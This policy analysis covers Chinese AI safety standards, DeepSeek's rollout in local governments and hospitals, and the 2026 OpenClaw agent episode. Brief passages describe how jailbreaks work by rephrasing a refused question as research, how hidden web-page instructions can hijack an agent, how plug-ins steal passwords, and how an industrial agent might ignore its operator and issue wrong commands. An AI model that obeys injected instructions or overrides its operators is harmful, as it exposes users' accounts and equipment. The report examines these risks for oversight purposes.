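Users would see far fewer failures than that. The 90 percent figure applies to the model's raw output, before any separate filter removes bad answers. A filter that caught 95 percent of the failures would reduce 1 million to 50,000. Most requests are also about everyday subjects such as recipes and homework rather than sensitive ones such as separatism. If only one in a hundred resembled the test questions and the rest were harmless, 10 million requests would produce about 10,000 failures before filtering.

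A model that fails none of 1,000 questions could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer would need about 3 million acceptable answers in a row. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but it is poor at ruling out rare, very harmful ones.

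An overall pass rate can also hide complete failure on one subject. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a developer needs to include only 40 on inaccurate or useless answers. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, so a model that failed every one could still score 98 percent.

The refusal test has the same weakness. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each of 17 risks, so a draw of 300 would contain about 12 on terrorism. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would pass with a refusal rate of 96 percent. Separate pass marks for each risk would fix this, though each risk would need many more questions for the results to be reliable.

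### Wrong advice and mistaken actions

For accuracy in general, the standard requires developers to use "technical measures" to reduce errors, and an assessor only has to confirm that the technical documents describe such measures. The standard sets no maximum error rate. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen models, all had hallucination rates above 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

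The standard requires a chatbot that gives medical information to have safeguards "appropriate to the level of risk", but doesn't specify them. It lists danger to a person's health as a risk, so an assessor could count harmful medical advice as a failure, but only if they recognised the error. An assessor who can spot a banned slogan may not know that a drug is unsafe for people with a particular kidney condition.

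The tests also judge each answer separately. According to Bit Wise, they require no red-teaming, in which testers try to get round a model's safeguards, for instance by rephrasing a refused question as academic research. Developers have to monitor for such attacks once the service is running, but there is no pass mark for how well a model resists them.

An AI agent can cause harm without writing anything objectionable. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one hotel night and it cancels the whole trip. Its message to the user may contain none of the 31 risks. To catch the mistake, a tester would have to compare the request with what the agent did in the booking system, and GB/T 45654 has no such test.

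Developers must reassess a model in-house after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important". They can therefore decide for themselves that a change is too small to need new tests, which may help explain why the CAC has recorded so few changes to filed services.

TC260's 2024 technical document also told developers to pay attention to severe risks such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. The national standard does not list these risks, but they appear in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document with no pass marks.

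### Labels and a new benchmark

Since 1 September 2025 China has required labels on AI-generated content. The accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. Providers add a visible or audible label to content that might mislead the public, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms check the metadata and tell users when a post is or may be AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

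Labels can help someone recognise a fake photograph of a flood, but they are much less useful on a chatbot's medical advice, since the patient already knows that a machine wrote it.

In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under MIIT, began work on a benchmark that may fill some of the gaps in GB/T 45654. It invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*), which is meant to cover content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers would use automatically altered inputs and stress tests, with human oversight, to look for hallucinations, data leaks and ways around a model's safeguards.

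The centre was one of the 41 drafters of GB/T 45654. Eight months after that standard took effect, the centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs. Like the standard, the new benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, so it may apply harder tests to the same list. The benchmark's value will depend partly on whether regulators require a minimum score and whether the companies that help build it see the questions in advance.

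### Standards that help adoption

China also writes standards to make AI easier to buy, connect and compare. SC42, a national subcommittee on AI, handles much of this work. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariats of both SC42 and TC260, so it supports both kinds of work.

SC42 and a related coordinating group had 280 standards in their national AI plan in July 2025 and 344 by December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The State Council published AI+ between those dates. The priorities in December included:

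- Nine documents on AI agents, seven of them on how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools.
- Nine documents that grade the intelligence of phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits and other devices.
- A maturity model that rates how far a company has adopted AI, under the headings of strategy, resources, application, management and efficiency.
- Industry-specific models and datasets, because China lacks enough high-quality data in Chinese.

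SC42 formed twelve new working groups in 2024, of which ten were for industrial applications, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025).

TC260's AI group had a much smaller programme. When it first met in spring 2026, it had five standards under development and eight new proposals. But the two totals are not a fair measure of priorities, because SC42's plan contains some standards on safety and governance, and TC260 has more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data, many of which also apply to AI. According to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026), MIIT put the number of "key" AI standards at nearly 200 in August 2026. That total does not separate the two purposes either.

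The dates tell us more than the totals.

| Subject | Standards that help adoption | Standards that limit harm |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | General requirements issued in February 2025 | GB/T 45654 issued in April 2025 |
| AI use within companies | Maturity model begun in October 2025 | Risk-management assessment published in October 2025 |
| Agents | Seven connection standards released in June 2026 | Mandatory security standard still a proposal in April 2026 |
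| Particular industries | Ten working groups formed in 2024 | TC260 sought drafters for finance, healthcare and broadcasting guides in July 2026 |

The February date comes from the catalogue entry for *GB/T 45288.1-2025* (2025); SESEC puts its publication in December.

The two kinds of standard appeared at about the same time for chatbots, but for agents, the rules on how to connect them came first. The June standards have some safety value, since an agent with a fixed identity is easier to trace. But they aimed to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses would adopt agents, according to Cao (2026) in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. In August, TC260 was still consulting on a guide to secure interaction between agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation*, 2026).

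A draft standard for grading AI applications by risk appeared on 15 July 2026, almost eleven months after the State Council asked for graded management. In the meantime, companies and officials worked towards the AI+ targets without it. The draft has five levels, based on how likely and how serious a harm would be, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026).

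### Does industry's convenience decide?

*China's approach to AI standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". Companies supply most of the technical knowledge, and they work hardest on standards that help them sell. Agent makers and device makers both gain from a common way to connect their products. But a rule that makes an agent stop and ask for approval adds cost and may annoy customers.

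The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) goes further, arguing that Chinese AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the state favours growth. Zhang thinks this leniency could leave regulation too far behind to prevent accidents. The deleted blacklist and the order of the agent standards fit that argument. Interviews at a 2026 AI conference in Shanghai fit it too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded from them that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance duty and not as a research priority of its own.

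Fast adoption may also produce detailed rules sooner, because regulators see real products and failures earlier. China's GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, sets numerical pass marks for chatbots. By contrast, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks developers to define their own risk levels, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires them to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see the Chinese pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to set measurable limits, which they could extend to catastrophic risks. The European and Californian rules already address those risks, while GB/T 45654 mainly covers content.

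TC260 published the first version of GB/T 45654 eighteen months before the State Council's AI+ plan, so the plan could not have prompted the standard. The CAC's wish to control what chatbots tell the public better explains both the early date and the choice of tests. No comparably powerful agency had made accurate medical advice its main concern.

Agents are a better test of whether adoption speeds up safety rules. They spread quickly in China in 2026, and by April the CAC had proposed a mandatory standard for them, with China Mobile leading the drafting. It would cover an agent's identity, its access to tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* also describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight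 standards. Regulators responded quickly, but many people had already installed the software by then.

Some participants in TC260's discussions objected that "intelligent agent" still had no clear definition and that binding rules might come too early and slow innovation. The concern is reasonable, since GB/T 45654 measures single answers from chatbots, and companies were already moving on to agents when it took effect. But requirements for human approval of large payments, a log of every action and a working off switch depend much less on how an agent works. TC260 could make those binding first and leave the more detailed technical tests until later.

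## AI in government offices and hospitals

Local governments and hospitals began widely installing large language models in early 2025, half a year before the State Council published the AI+ plan. Many chose DeepSeek's models, because they were cheap and institutions could run them on their own machines. DeepSeek had just released R1. The CAC and the NDRC issued guidelines for government offices that October, when many of the systems were already running.

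### DeepSeek in local government

At the end of 2023, Chinese officials' use of large models was still at an "initial exploratory stage", according to CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023). At least 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March 2025, within about two months of R1's release, according to Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025).

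The 72 governments used the model for very different tasks. Beijing launched an "AI civil servant" that answers companies' questions about registration and forms at any hour. Guiyang, in the southwest, added DeepSeek to a chatbot, a public hotline and the system that dispatches its emergency services. A city official said the dispatch system could help save lives by recommending first aid. The number of governments using the model is a poor measure of risk, because wrong first-aid advice could kill someone, while a wrong answer about a form wastes time.

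Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 AI "public servants" that handle 240 administrative processes, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*. The district claimed that:

- Preparing a customised document took minutes instead of five days.
- The software sorted 95 percent of public requests correctly, up from 70 percent.
- It corrected the format of documents with more than 95 percent accuracy.
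- It could produce a labour arbitration document in one second.

The district reported these figures itself. If the second is right, the share of misdirected requests fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. That is a real benefit, and staff can redirect the remaining 5 percent. The third figure concerns only layout. The same software drafts administrative penalties, and a perfectly formatted notice can still cite the wrong law or punish the wrong person.

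Futian district assigns each system a human "guardian" and holds that person accountable if something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to check the output. But reading every document takes up much of the time the software saves, and a guardian who checks only a sample may be blamed for an error they never saw.

Some city leaders also wanted officials to use the model when making decisions. In February 2025 An Wei, the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, urged senior officials to master models such as DeepSeek and make full use of AI in "decision-making, analysis and problem-solving". Officials in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi, received almost the same instruction, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*. Because superiors judge them on how well they carry out such instructions, officials had a reason to use the model even where it did not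 help.

A model's role in a bad decision is harder to trace than its role in a bad document. If an official asks DeepSeek which of three districts most needs a clinic and then recommends the one it names, the file may contain only the official's reasons.

### All-in-one machines

Many institutions bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine" (一体机), a server that comes with the model and the software to run it installed. The buyer can keep its data on site and does not need to assemble a system. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, which summarises a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, adds that Chinese customers are less used to paying for software alone.

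Leiphone reporter Erica Zhao found that the market had cooled by mid-2025. Only one leading vendor reported a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. After April, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Vendors often announced that a machine worked with a customer's application before doing the adaptation, which could take months of testing and debugging.

According to ChinAI, the early buyers were mainly state-owned firms and local governments that wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek. They paid little attention to the software or to whether they needed the full model or a "distilled" one, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Two offices that report using DeepSeek may therefore have systems of very different quality.

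Most of this evidence comes from people who sell the machines. Weak repeat sales could also mean that one machine was enough or that the customer had moved to a cloud service. But Thome, who accepted the 72 reported deployments as real, also found that governments used the technology mainly for customer and business services in the short term. As of late March 2025, Thome knew of no widespread failures, as one would expect if many machines were little used.

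Shallow use limits the harm an AI system can do because few decisions depend on it. The risk rises if staff later rely on a system that the buyer installed for show and never properly tested. For example, a new manager might connect an idle server to benefit records or the emergency hotline because the office has already paid for it.

An institution that runs its own local copy of a model also has to maintain it. Suppose 800 institutions each run a copy and the developer releases an urgent fix. If 90 percent install it within a month, 80 still have the faulty version. An office also has to update the model's reference material when the law changes. A vendor that sells a machine and expects no second order has little commercial reason to help with either task.

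### Hospitals and the JAMA warning

Hospitals adopted DeepSeek even faster than governments did. At least 300 were using its models for diagnosis and medical decision support by early March 2025. In April the American medical journal JAMA published a warning by a group of researchers that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon', Chinese medical researchers* (2025) describes their main concerns:

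- DeepSeek can produce plausible but false statements, which creates a "substantial clinical risk".
- Doctors may trust its output too readily and make errors in diagnosis or treatment.
- More careful doctors have to check the output, sometimes when a patient needs a quick decision.
- Installing the model on site keeps data in the hospital but makes the hospital responsible for security, and many hospitals lack the means to protect it.
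- Patients with a smartphone but poor access to a doctor may follow AI advice that no clinician has checked.

Wong told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor an AI model in a hospital. Wong also feared that accidents could destroy trust in the technology and delay its use in healthcare by years.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025) provides the best evidence on what hospitals did before launch. The paper reports 58 deployments in 48 of China's top 100 hospitals, based on a search of their websites and WeChat accounts. The first dated from 10 February 2025, and 36 more followed within a month. It also found 27 studies of DeepSeek's medical performance, but 20 of them appeared after May, so most of the hospitals had installed the model before there was much research on it.

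| What hospitals reported | Deployments (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Help with diagnosis | 35 |
| Recommendations on treatment and medication | 23 |
| An assessment before deployment | 21 |
| Results of that assessment | 13 |
| Possible risks and how to reduce them | 5 |

None of the hospitals explained how it had tested the model or on which cases. Some may have tested thoroughly without publishing anything, so the table shows only what they disclosed. But these were leading hospitals, which probably have more staff and money for testing than a county hospital.

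Hospitals also described the model more favourably than researchers did. Thirteen of the 27 studies mentioned inappropriate recommendations as a risk, but only one of the 58 hospital disclosures did. But half the studies used 21 cases or fewer, most of them simulated, and none examined a system that a hospital had installed. Zhang et al. (2026) likewise judged the research on DeepSeek in healthcare to be mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

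### What a wrong diagnosis rate shows

DeepSeek had reached more than 820 Chinese hospitals by May 2025, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the model on real patient records from ten hospitals. They removed the diagnosis from each admission note, asked the model to make its own, and compared its answer with a diagnosis that specialists had confirmed.

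R1 was right in 30 of 47 cases, or 64 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could be between about 50 and 77 percent. A reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, also got 30 right, so the errors were not unique to DeepSeek. R1 extracted facts from a discharge summary with 98 percent accuracy and scored about 84 percent at summarising. This suggests that hospitals could use the model with less risk for paperwork than for diagnosis.

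The test covered models from early 2025, using only text translated into English. Newer models may do better. The researchers also tested the models without a doctor, whereas a hospital patient is supposed to have a doctor as well as the model.

What matters to the patient is whether the doctor does better with the model than without it. Suppose that a doctor working alone is wrong in a share *h* of cases. The model helps the doctor correct a share *g* of those errors, but it also talks the doctor out of a share *r* of correct diagnoses. It reduces errors overall only if

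*h* × *g* > (1 − *h*) × *r*

In a hypothetical example, a doctor is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a model helps correct 30 percent of those errors, a gain of 3 percentage points. If the model also leads the doctor to abandon 2 percent of correct diagnoses, the loss is 1.8 points, and patients still benefit overall. If it does so for 4 percent, the loss is 3.6 points, and patients would be better off without the model. Overreliance matters so much because doctors are right most of the time, so even a small tendency to defer to the model can cancel its benefit. A hospital can measure both effects by having doctors diagnose similar cases with and without the model.

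### From shared models to hospital systems

Since 2025, leading hospitals have gone beyond installing a general model. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai led the development of its own model, Med-Go, which retrieves a patient's history and makes suggestions during the consultation. Med-Go now runs in 46 community health centres in the city's Pudong district and more than 30 large hospitals elsewhere, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

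West China Hospital in Chengdu says its documentation agent wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record. If those figures are right, doctors gained a lot of time for patients. But the figures don't measure accuracy, and a mistake in a record can affect the patient's later care. If the agent leaves out an allergy, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug, even if that doctor doesn't use AI.

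Hospitals have trouble funding the maintenance of AI systems. 新华网 reported in July 2026 that they cannot charge patients separately for an AI-assisted diagnosis, although a system can cost several million yuan to develop. One hospital manager said this left hospitals with little reason to pay for large updates. Managers of small clinics said running costs discouraged them from using AI. Some people in the field also worried that AI would give wrong prompts for rare diseases, where local doctors are least able to spot mistakes.

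In October 2025 the National Health Commission and four other agencies nevertheless called for nearly all primary care providers, including small clinics, to use AI assistance in diagnosis and treatment by 2030. By then, larger hospitals should generally use AI to read medical images and support clinical decisions. The agencies also want risk-based management of AI, tests of large models in use, and closer monitoring of medical quality. They expect standards to be largely complete by 2030 but want "wide" use by 2027, so many clinics could install these systems before the standards are ready.

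### Who may prescribe

China has a firmer rule for prescriptions. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on online medical care forbid AI to replace a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically, and they require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription. In February 2025, during the rush to install DeepSeek, Hunan province repeated the ban for internet hospitals. Beijing, Shanghai and Fujian had issued similar bans since 2022, according to Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025).

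Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, told Global Times that the ban makes clear who is responsible if a patient comes to harm. The rules also require online providers to keep a full record of each consultation, report adverse events and open their data to a provincial supervision platform. This reporting is much better than what is available for most other uses of AI. But the platform's list of priority data does not include whether AI was used, so officials could see a cluster of bad prescriptions without learning that the doctors had used the same model.

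The 2022 rules cover online care. In a hospital ward, a doctor can read the model's recommendation, agree with it and sign. The doctor is then legally responsible, but the patient is safer only if the doctor has really considered the case. Ethics guidelines from August 2026 for research on AI in medical imaging also leave the final diagnosis to doctors, and they forbid researchers to exaggerate a model's performance, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026).

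*Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal study, reported no medical liability disputes over hospitals' use of DeepSeek when it was written. This is mildly reassuring, although patients may not have known that a model was involved.

### The October 2025 guidelines

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the NDRC, both promote and restrict AI in government offices. They recommend 13 uses, from answering the public's questions to predicting disasters, and encourage officials to explore AI agents. Their main restrictions respond to problems that the wave of DeepSeek deployments had exposed or made more likely.

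| Rule | Fault it addresses | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Use filed models for general tasks | Models that no regulator has tested | Specialised tasks may use custom models |
| Keep AI in a "supportive" role | Officials who let a model decide | Each department defines the limits |
| Check what the public receives | Hallucinations | Human review is one of several methods |
| Counties use the higher-level government's models | Scattered copies and duplicate spending | Applies "in principle" |
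| Avoid digital formalism | Systems built or used for show | No measure of what counts as show |

The first rule was aimed at companies that supplied governments without having registered a model. CAICT counted at least 56 companies that had supplied large models to Chinese governments by late 2023, and only 15 of them had registered one. Some of the others may have been waiting for approval, since model filing had begun only that August. The rule also extends filing to internal office tools, which the 2023 regulations on generative AI do not cover.

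The filing rule covers tasks such as drafting documents and answering routine questions, but for law enforcement and market-risk prediction, departments may train specialised models on their own data. A mistake in those fields can get someone fined or ruin their business, so the rule is weakest where errors matter most. The guidelines ask departments to test every government model's content, functions and security weaknesses before launch, but they set no pass mark.

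Zhengzhou officials who were instructed to use DeepSeek in decisions were also told that it would support them. Describing a model's role as supportive does not ensure that a person makes the decision. That depends on how much time the person has, what evidence they see and whether they can reject the model's answer without justifying it. A department could check this by counting how often staff overrule the model. If they never do, this would suggest that nobody is reviewing its answers, unless the model makes no mistakes.

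For services to the public, the guidelines require departments to enforce content review strictly. They list human review, automatic filtering and cross-checking between several models as possible methods, so a person does not have to read every answer. This is reasonable for questions about opening hours but riskier for advice on who qualifies for a benefit, because models trained on similar text may give the same wrong answer. Departments must also display a warning about the model's limits and label its output.

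### One model for many counties

The rule for counties addresses the all-in-one machines most directly. Provinces may run models centrally and offer them to lower-level governments. Counties and townships should use those models rather than build their own. A province can then install a fix once, keep one set of logs and hire a few specialists instead of expecting every county to find its own.

Centralisation can also spread errors. If the province's model misstates a pension rule, a hundred counties may turn away the same kind of applicant. Separate systems would offer some protection if they differed enough, but counties that each install DeepSeek would share many of its faults, and each would have to find and repair them alone. For most government work, central provision is probably safer as long as the province tests updates in a few places first.

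The guidelines apply to government departments, so the county rule does not determine what a county hospital should install. The health agencies take a milder approach by supporting provinces that organise AI image diagnosis centrally. A shared service could also spare small clinics maintenance they cannot afford.

### Digital formalism

"Digital formalism" (数字形式主义) is the official term for digital projects that officials build or use for show, without real benefit. The guidelines tell departments to avoid chasing technical novelty, building systems without prior review, neglecting them afterwards, forcing staff to use them, and repeatedly asking people for the same data.

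This matches what Leiphone found among early buyers of DeepSeek machines. The rule is also a safety measure, although the guidelines present it mainly as a way to reduce waste and the burden on junior staff. An office that buys a system for a press release has little reason to test it, and staff who must use a tool to meet a quota may accept its output without reading it.

The rule conflicts with the pressure to raise adoption, and adoption is easier to count than formalism. The guidelines propose that companies build and run the systems and that governments pay according to use. This may help, because an office would spend little on a model that nobody needs. But the supplier would earn more when officials use the model more, so it would have no financial reason to discourage pointless or risky use.

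### Whether the guidelines bind

The CAC and the NDRC call their document a "basic reference" for officials and name no penalties for ignoring it. Some of its contents are binding under other rules. A department that offers a chatbot to the public must follow the 2023 regulations on generative AI, and an official who types a state secret into an unapproved model is breaking secrecy rules. The document cites no such rules for its limits on county models or the supportive role it gives AI. Whether officials follow these parts depends on whether their superiors take them seriously when approving budgets and judging performance.

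The guidelines require activity logs, regular audits and reports of safety incidents, but departments do not have to publish any of these, so compliance by late 2026 is hard to judge from outside. Some breaches would be publicly visible, such as a county's tender for its own large model, but others would appear only in internal records, such as a reviewer approving every answer unread. In 2026 the authorities also issued separate bans on the AI agent OpenClaw in state offices.

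## The OpenClaw episode of 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. In March 2026, several Chinese districts drafted subsidies for it in the same week that central agencies warned about its security. This overlap makes the episode a fairly direct test of whether local incentives outpace central caution.

### What OpenClaw does

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It contains no AI model, so the user must choose one from an AI company. OpenClaw then breaks a goal into smaller tasks, connects the model to email, calendars and other software, and keeps a memory of past work (Gordon, *'Raise a lobster'*, 2026). Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster" after its red logo.

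To do this work, the agent needs permission to read files, run programs and use accounts. If it misunderstands a request, it may delete someone's email. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Some OpenClaw plug-ins steal passwords. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that CNCERT, China's national cyber-response centre, described all three dangers. Weak default settings made the danger worse, because a beginner who accepted them could leave the agent open to strangers on the internet. Model filing does not test permissions or settings.

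### A month from advisory to craze

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's vulnerability database issues a first advisory |
| 6 March | Crowds queue at Tencent's headquarters for free installation |
| 7 March | Shenzhen's Longgang district drafts subsidies |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone does the same |
| 10 March | CNCERT warns the public |
| 11 March | News agencies report restrictions in state offices and banks |
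| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association publish fuller guidelines |
| 8 May | The CAC, NDRC and MIIT issue national guidelines on agents |

According to CGTN (2026), the February advisory from MIIT's database warned that OpenClaw's default or careless settings could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers on which customers could run the agent. Running it there can be safer than installing it at home because the agent is kept away from the customer's own files, though the customer may still give it the password to an email account.

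On 6 March, hundreds of people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, according to EyeShenzhen (2026); Gordon puts the number at nearly 1,000 and mentions students, retirees and office workers. Others paid 300 yuan for remote installation or 500 to 1,500 yuan for a home visit. The queue formed a day before the first district published its draft, so local subsidies did not start the craze.

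### What the districts offered

The first line of the Longgang District Government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, presented the subsidies as a way to carry out the national AI+ campaign and a Shenzhen plan for "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a team. Shenzhen aims to have more than 10 communities of these companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026).

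News reports gave Longgang's maximum as 2 million, 4 million or 10 million yuan. All three figures appear in the draft, but they cover different things.

| District | Maximum (yuan) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang | 2 million | Writing important code, industry plug-ins or robot applications |
| Longgang | 2 million a year per firm | Up to 40% of the cost of buying or building an OpenClaw system |
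| Longgang | 4 million | Up to half the cost of a showcase project, with or without OpenClaw |
| Longgang | 10 million | An investment in return for shares in a young one-person company |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 5 million | Key technologies such as robots and automated inspection |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 10 million | Vouchers for computing power |

Gordon calls Longgang's 10 million yuan a grant, but the district would own part of the company in return. The Wuxi figure comes from *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026), and the money is a reward for new technology, not installation. Liao and Chen describe Hefei's 10 million yuan as computing vouchers, while Xinhua describes it only as financial support.

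Ordinary users stood to receive less money than the headlines suggested. A Longgang firm would have to spend 5 million yuan on OpenClaw to receive the full 2 million. But the district also rewarded adoption itself by subsidizing platforms that install the agent free of charge and offering 30 percent off a ready-to-use "lobster box".

*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that six districts published draft policies within a week, with nearly identical measures. On 10 March, the day of CNCERT's warning, another Shenzhen district, Longhua, offered up to 20 million yuan for key projects involving AI agents, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). This pattern is consistent with officials copying and outbidding one another. The competition was not universal, however, as Cheng found no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw from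 the city governments of Beijing or Shanghai.

Longgang attached no security condition to any of its ten measures, but Wuxi's draft would require cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw to grant only the permissions a task needs, keep the agent out of sensitive folders and hold regular security exercises. The draft, which Wuxi published a day before CNCERT's warning, shows that a district can promote a product and set safety terms for it at the same time.

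All of these were drafts for public comment. That week the districts were offering to pay for adoption, but they may not yet have paid anyone.

### How late the warnings came

CNCERT belongs to the CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). In a warning on 10 March, CNCERT called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile" and noted that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation (China Daily, 2026).

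CNCERT's warning came three days after Longgang's draft. Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* dates the draft to 9 March, which would make the gap one day. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) dates the warning to 12 March, which would instead make it five. On any of these dates, the centre reacted within a week.

MIIT's database warned of the same weaknesses in a February advisory, 30 days before Longgang's draft. The district therefore had a month to add a security condition, and a lack of information doesn't explain why it added none.

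On 11 March, MIIT's vulnerability database published a list of six things OpenClaw users should do and six they should avoid. The recommendations included installing the latest official version, keeping the agent off the open internet, requiring human approval before it deletes files or sends data, and checking plug-in code. This is good advice for a company with a security team, but a retiree who needed an engineer to install OpenClaw is unlikely to read a plug-in's code.

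Industrial firms received a sharper warning from the national industrial security centre, reported in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026). The centre said an agent on a control-room computer might ignore its operator and issue wrong commands, which could stop a production line, wreck equipment or cause an accident. It advised firms not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions "in principle" and never to connect it directly to industrial control networks. Meanwhile, MIIT's own manufacturing plan was promoting industrial agents.

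### Who was restricted

Government agencies and state firms, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees were also barred from installing it on personal phones that used the company's network. heise's *AI bot hype in China* reports that staff who already had it were told to inform their superiors and remove it if necessary, and that some notices may have covered the families of military personnel. These accounts rely on unnamed people who had seen or knew of the notices, but Reuters confirmed the warnings to staff with two sources of its own.

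| Group | What central bodies did in March |
|---|---|
| State agencies, state firms and state banks | Warned staff against installation, and banned it for some |
| Industrial companies | Advised strict limits on permissions and connections |
| Cloud companies and developers | Issued security recommendations |
| Other private firms and individuals | Issued warnings and advice |

Restrictions on OpenClaw did not match risk very closely. Bank employees told Liao and Chen that their internal networks strictly limited such tools, while some brokerages were trying out OpenClaw for research and trading strategies. MIIT had warned in its database that an agent without an emergency stop might place orders repeatedly, which could lose clients' money at any brokerage, whether state-owned or private.

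State support for OpenClaw went beyond the districts. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* reports that the National Supercomputing Internet Platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens (the units of text that a model processes) over two weeks, then charged 0.1 yuan per million. The free tokens were worth only one yuan at that rate, but the low price removed one of the few remaining reasons for a beginner to hesitate.

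### Reported losses

Evidence of actual harm is patchy. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, reports that more than 1,800 exposed installations worldwide had leaked passwords and other credentials by late January. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* later put the number of exposed installations worldwide at over 340,000. The second figure counts every installation that outsiders could reach, whether or not it leaked anything, so comparing the two does not show whether harm grew.

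The university also warned that paid installers could plant malicious software or steal access keys. Liao and Chen repeat a developer's plausible but third-hand story about a friend who left a browser open to the internet while using OpenClaw and then found a credit card fraudulently charged almost to its limit.

CNCERT said that bad installations had already created serious risks, but neither MIIT's advice nor the industrial warning includes a count of victims or losses. A low number of known cases would be weak evidence that harm was rare, since victims may never connect a stolen password with the agent.

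### Subsidies after the warnings

Local support continued after the warnings. On 16 March, Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, issued a plan for AI one-person companies that runs to 2028, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). Shenzhen's Qianhai zone offers such companies up to three months' free use of a platform with built-in OpenClaw installation, under the Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*.

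Other governments supported the companies without naming the software. In Shanghai, the Yangpu District Government's *关于支持打造OPC超级个体社区的若干措施* (2026), issued in final form on 13 May, includes flats for founders at no more than 1,000 yuan a month. In Beijing, the Dongcheng District Government's draft *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施* would cover half of a company's spending on computing or models, up to 1 million yuan. It mentions agents only in general terms.

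Longgang left the start date blank in its draft and does not appear to have published a final version, so it is unclear whether the warnings led the district to change or drop its terms.

### National rules for agents

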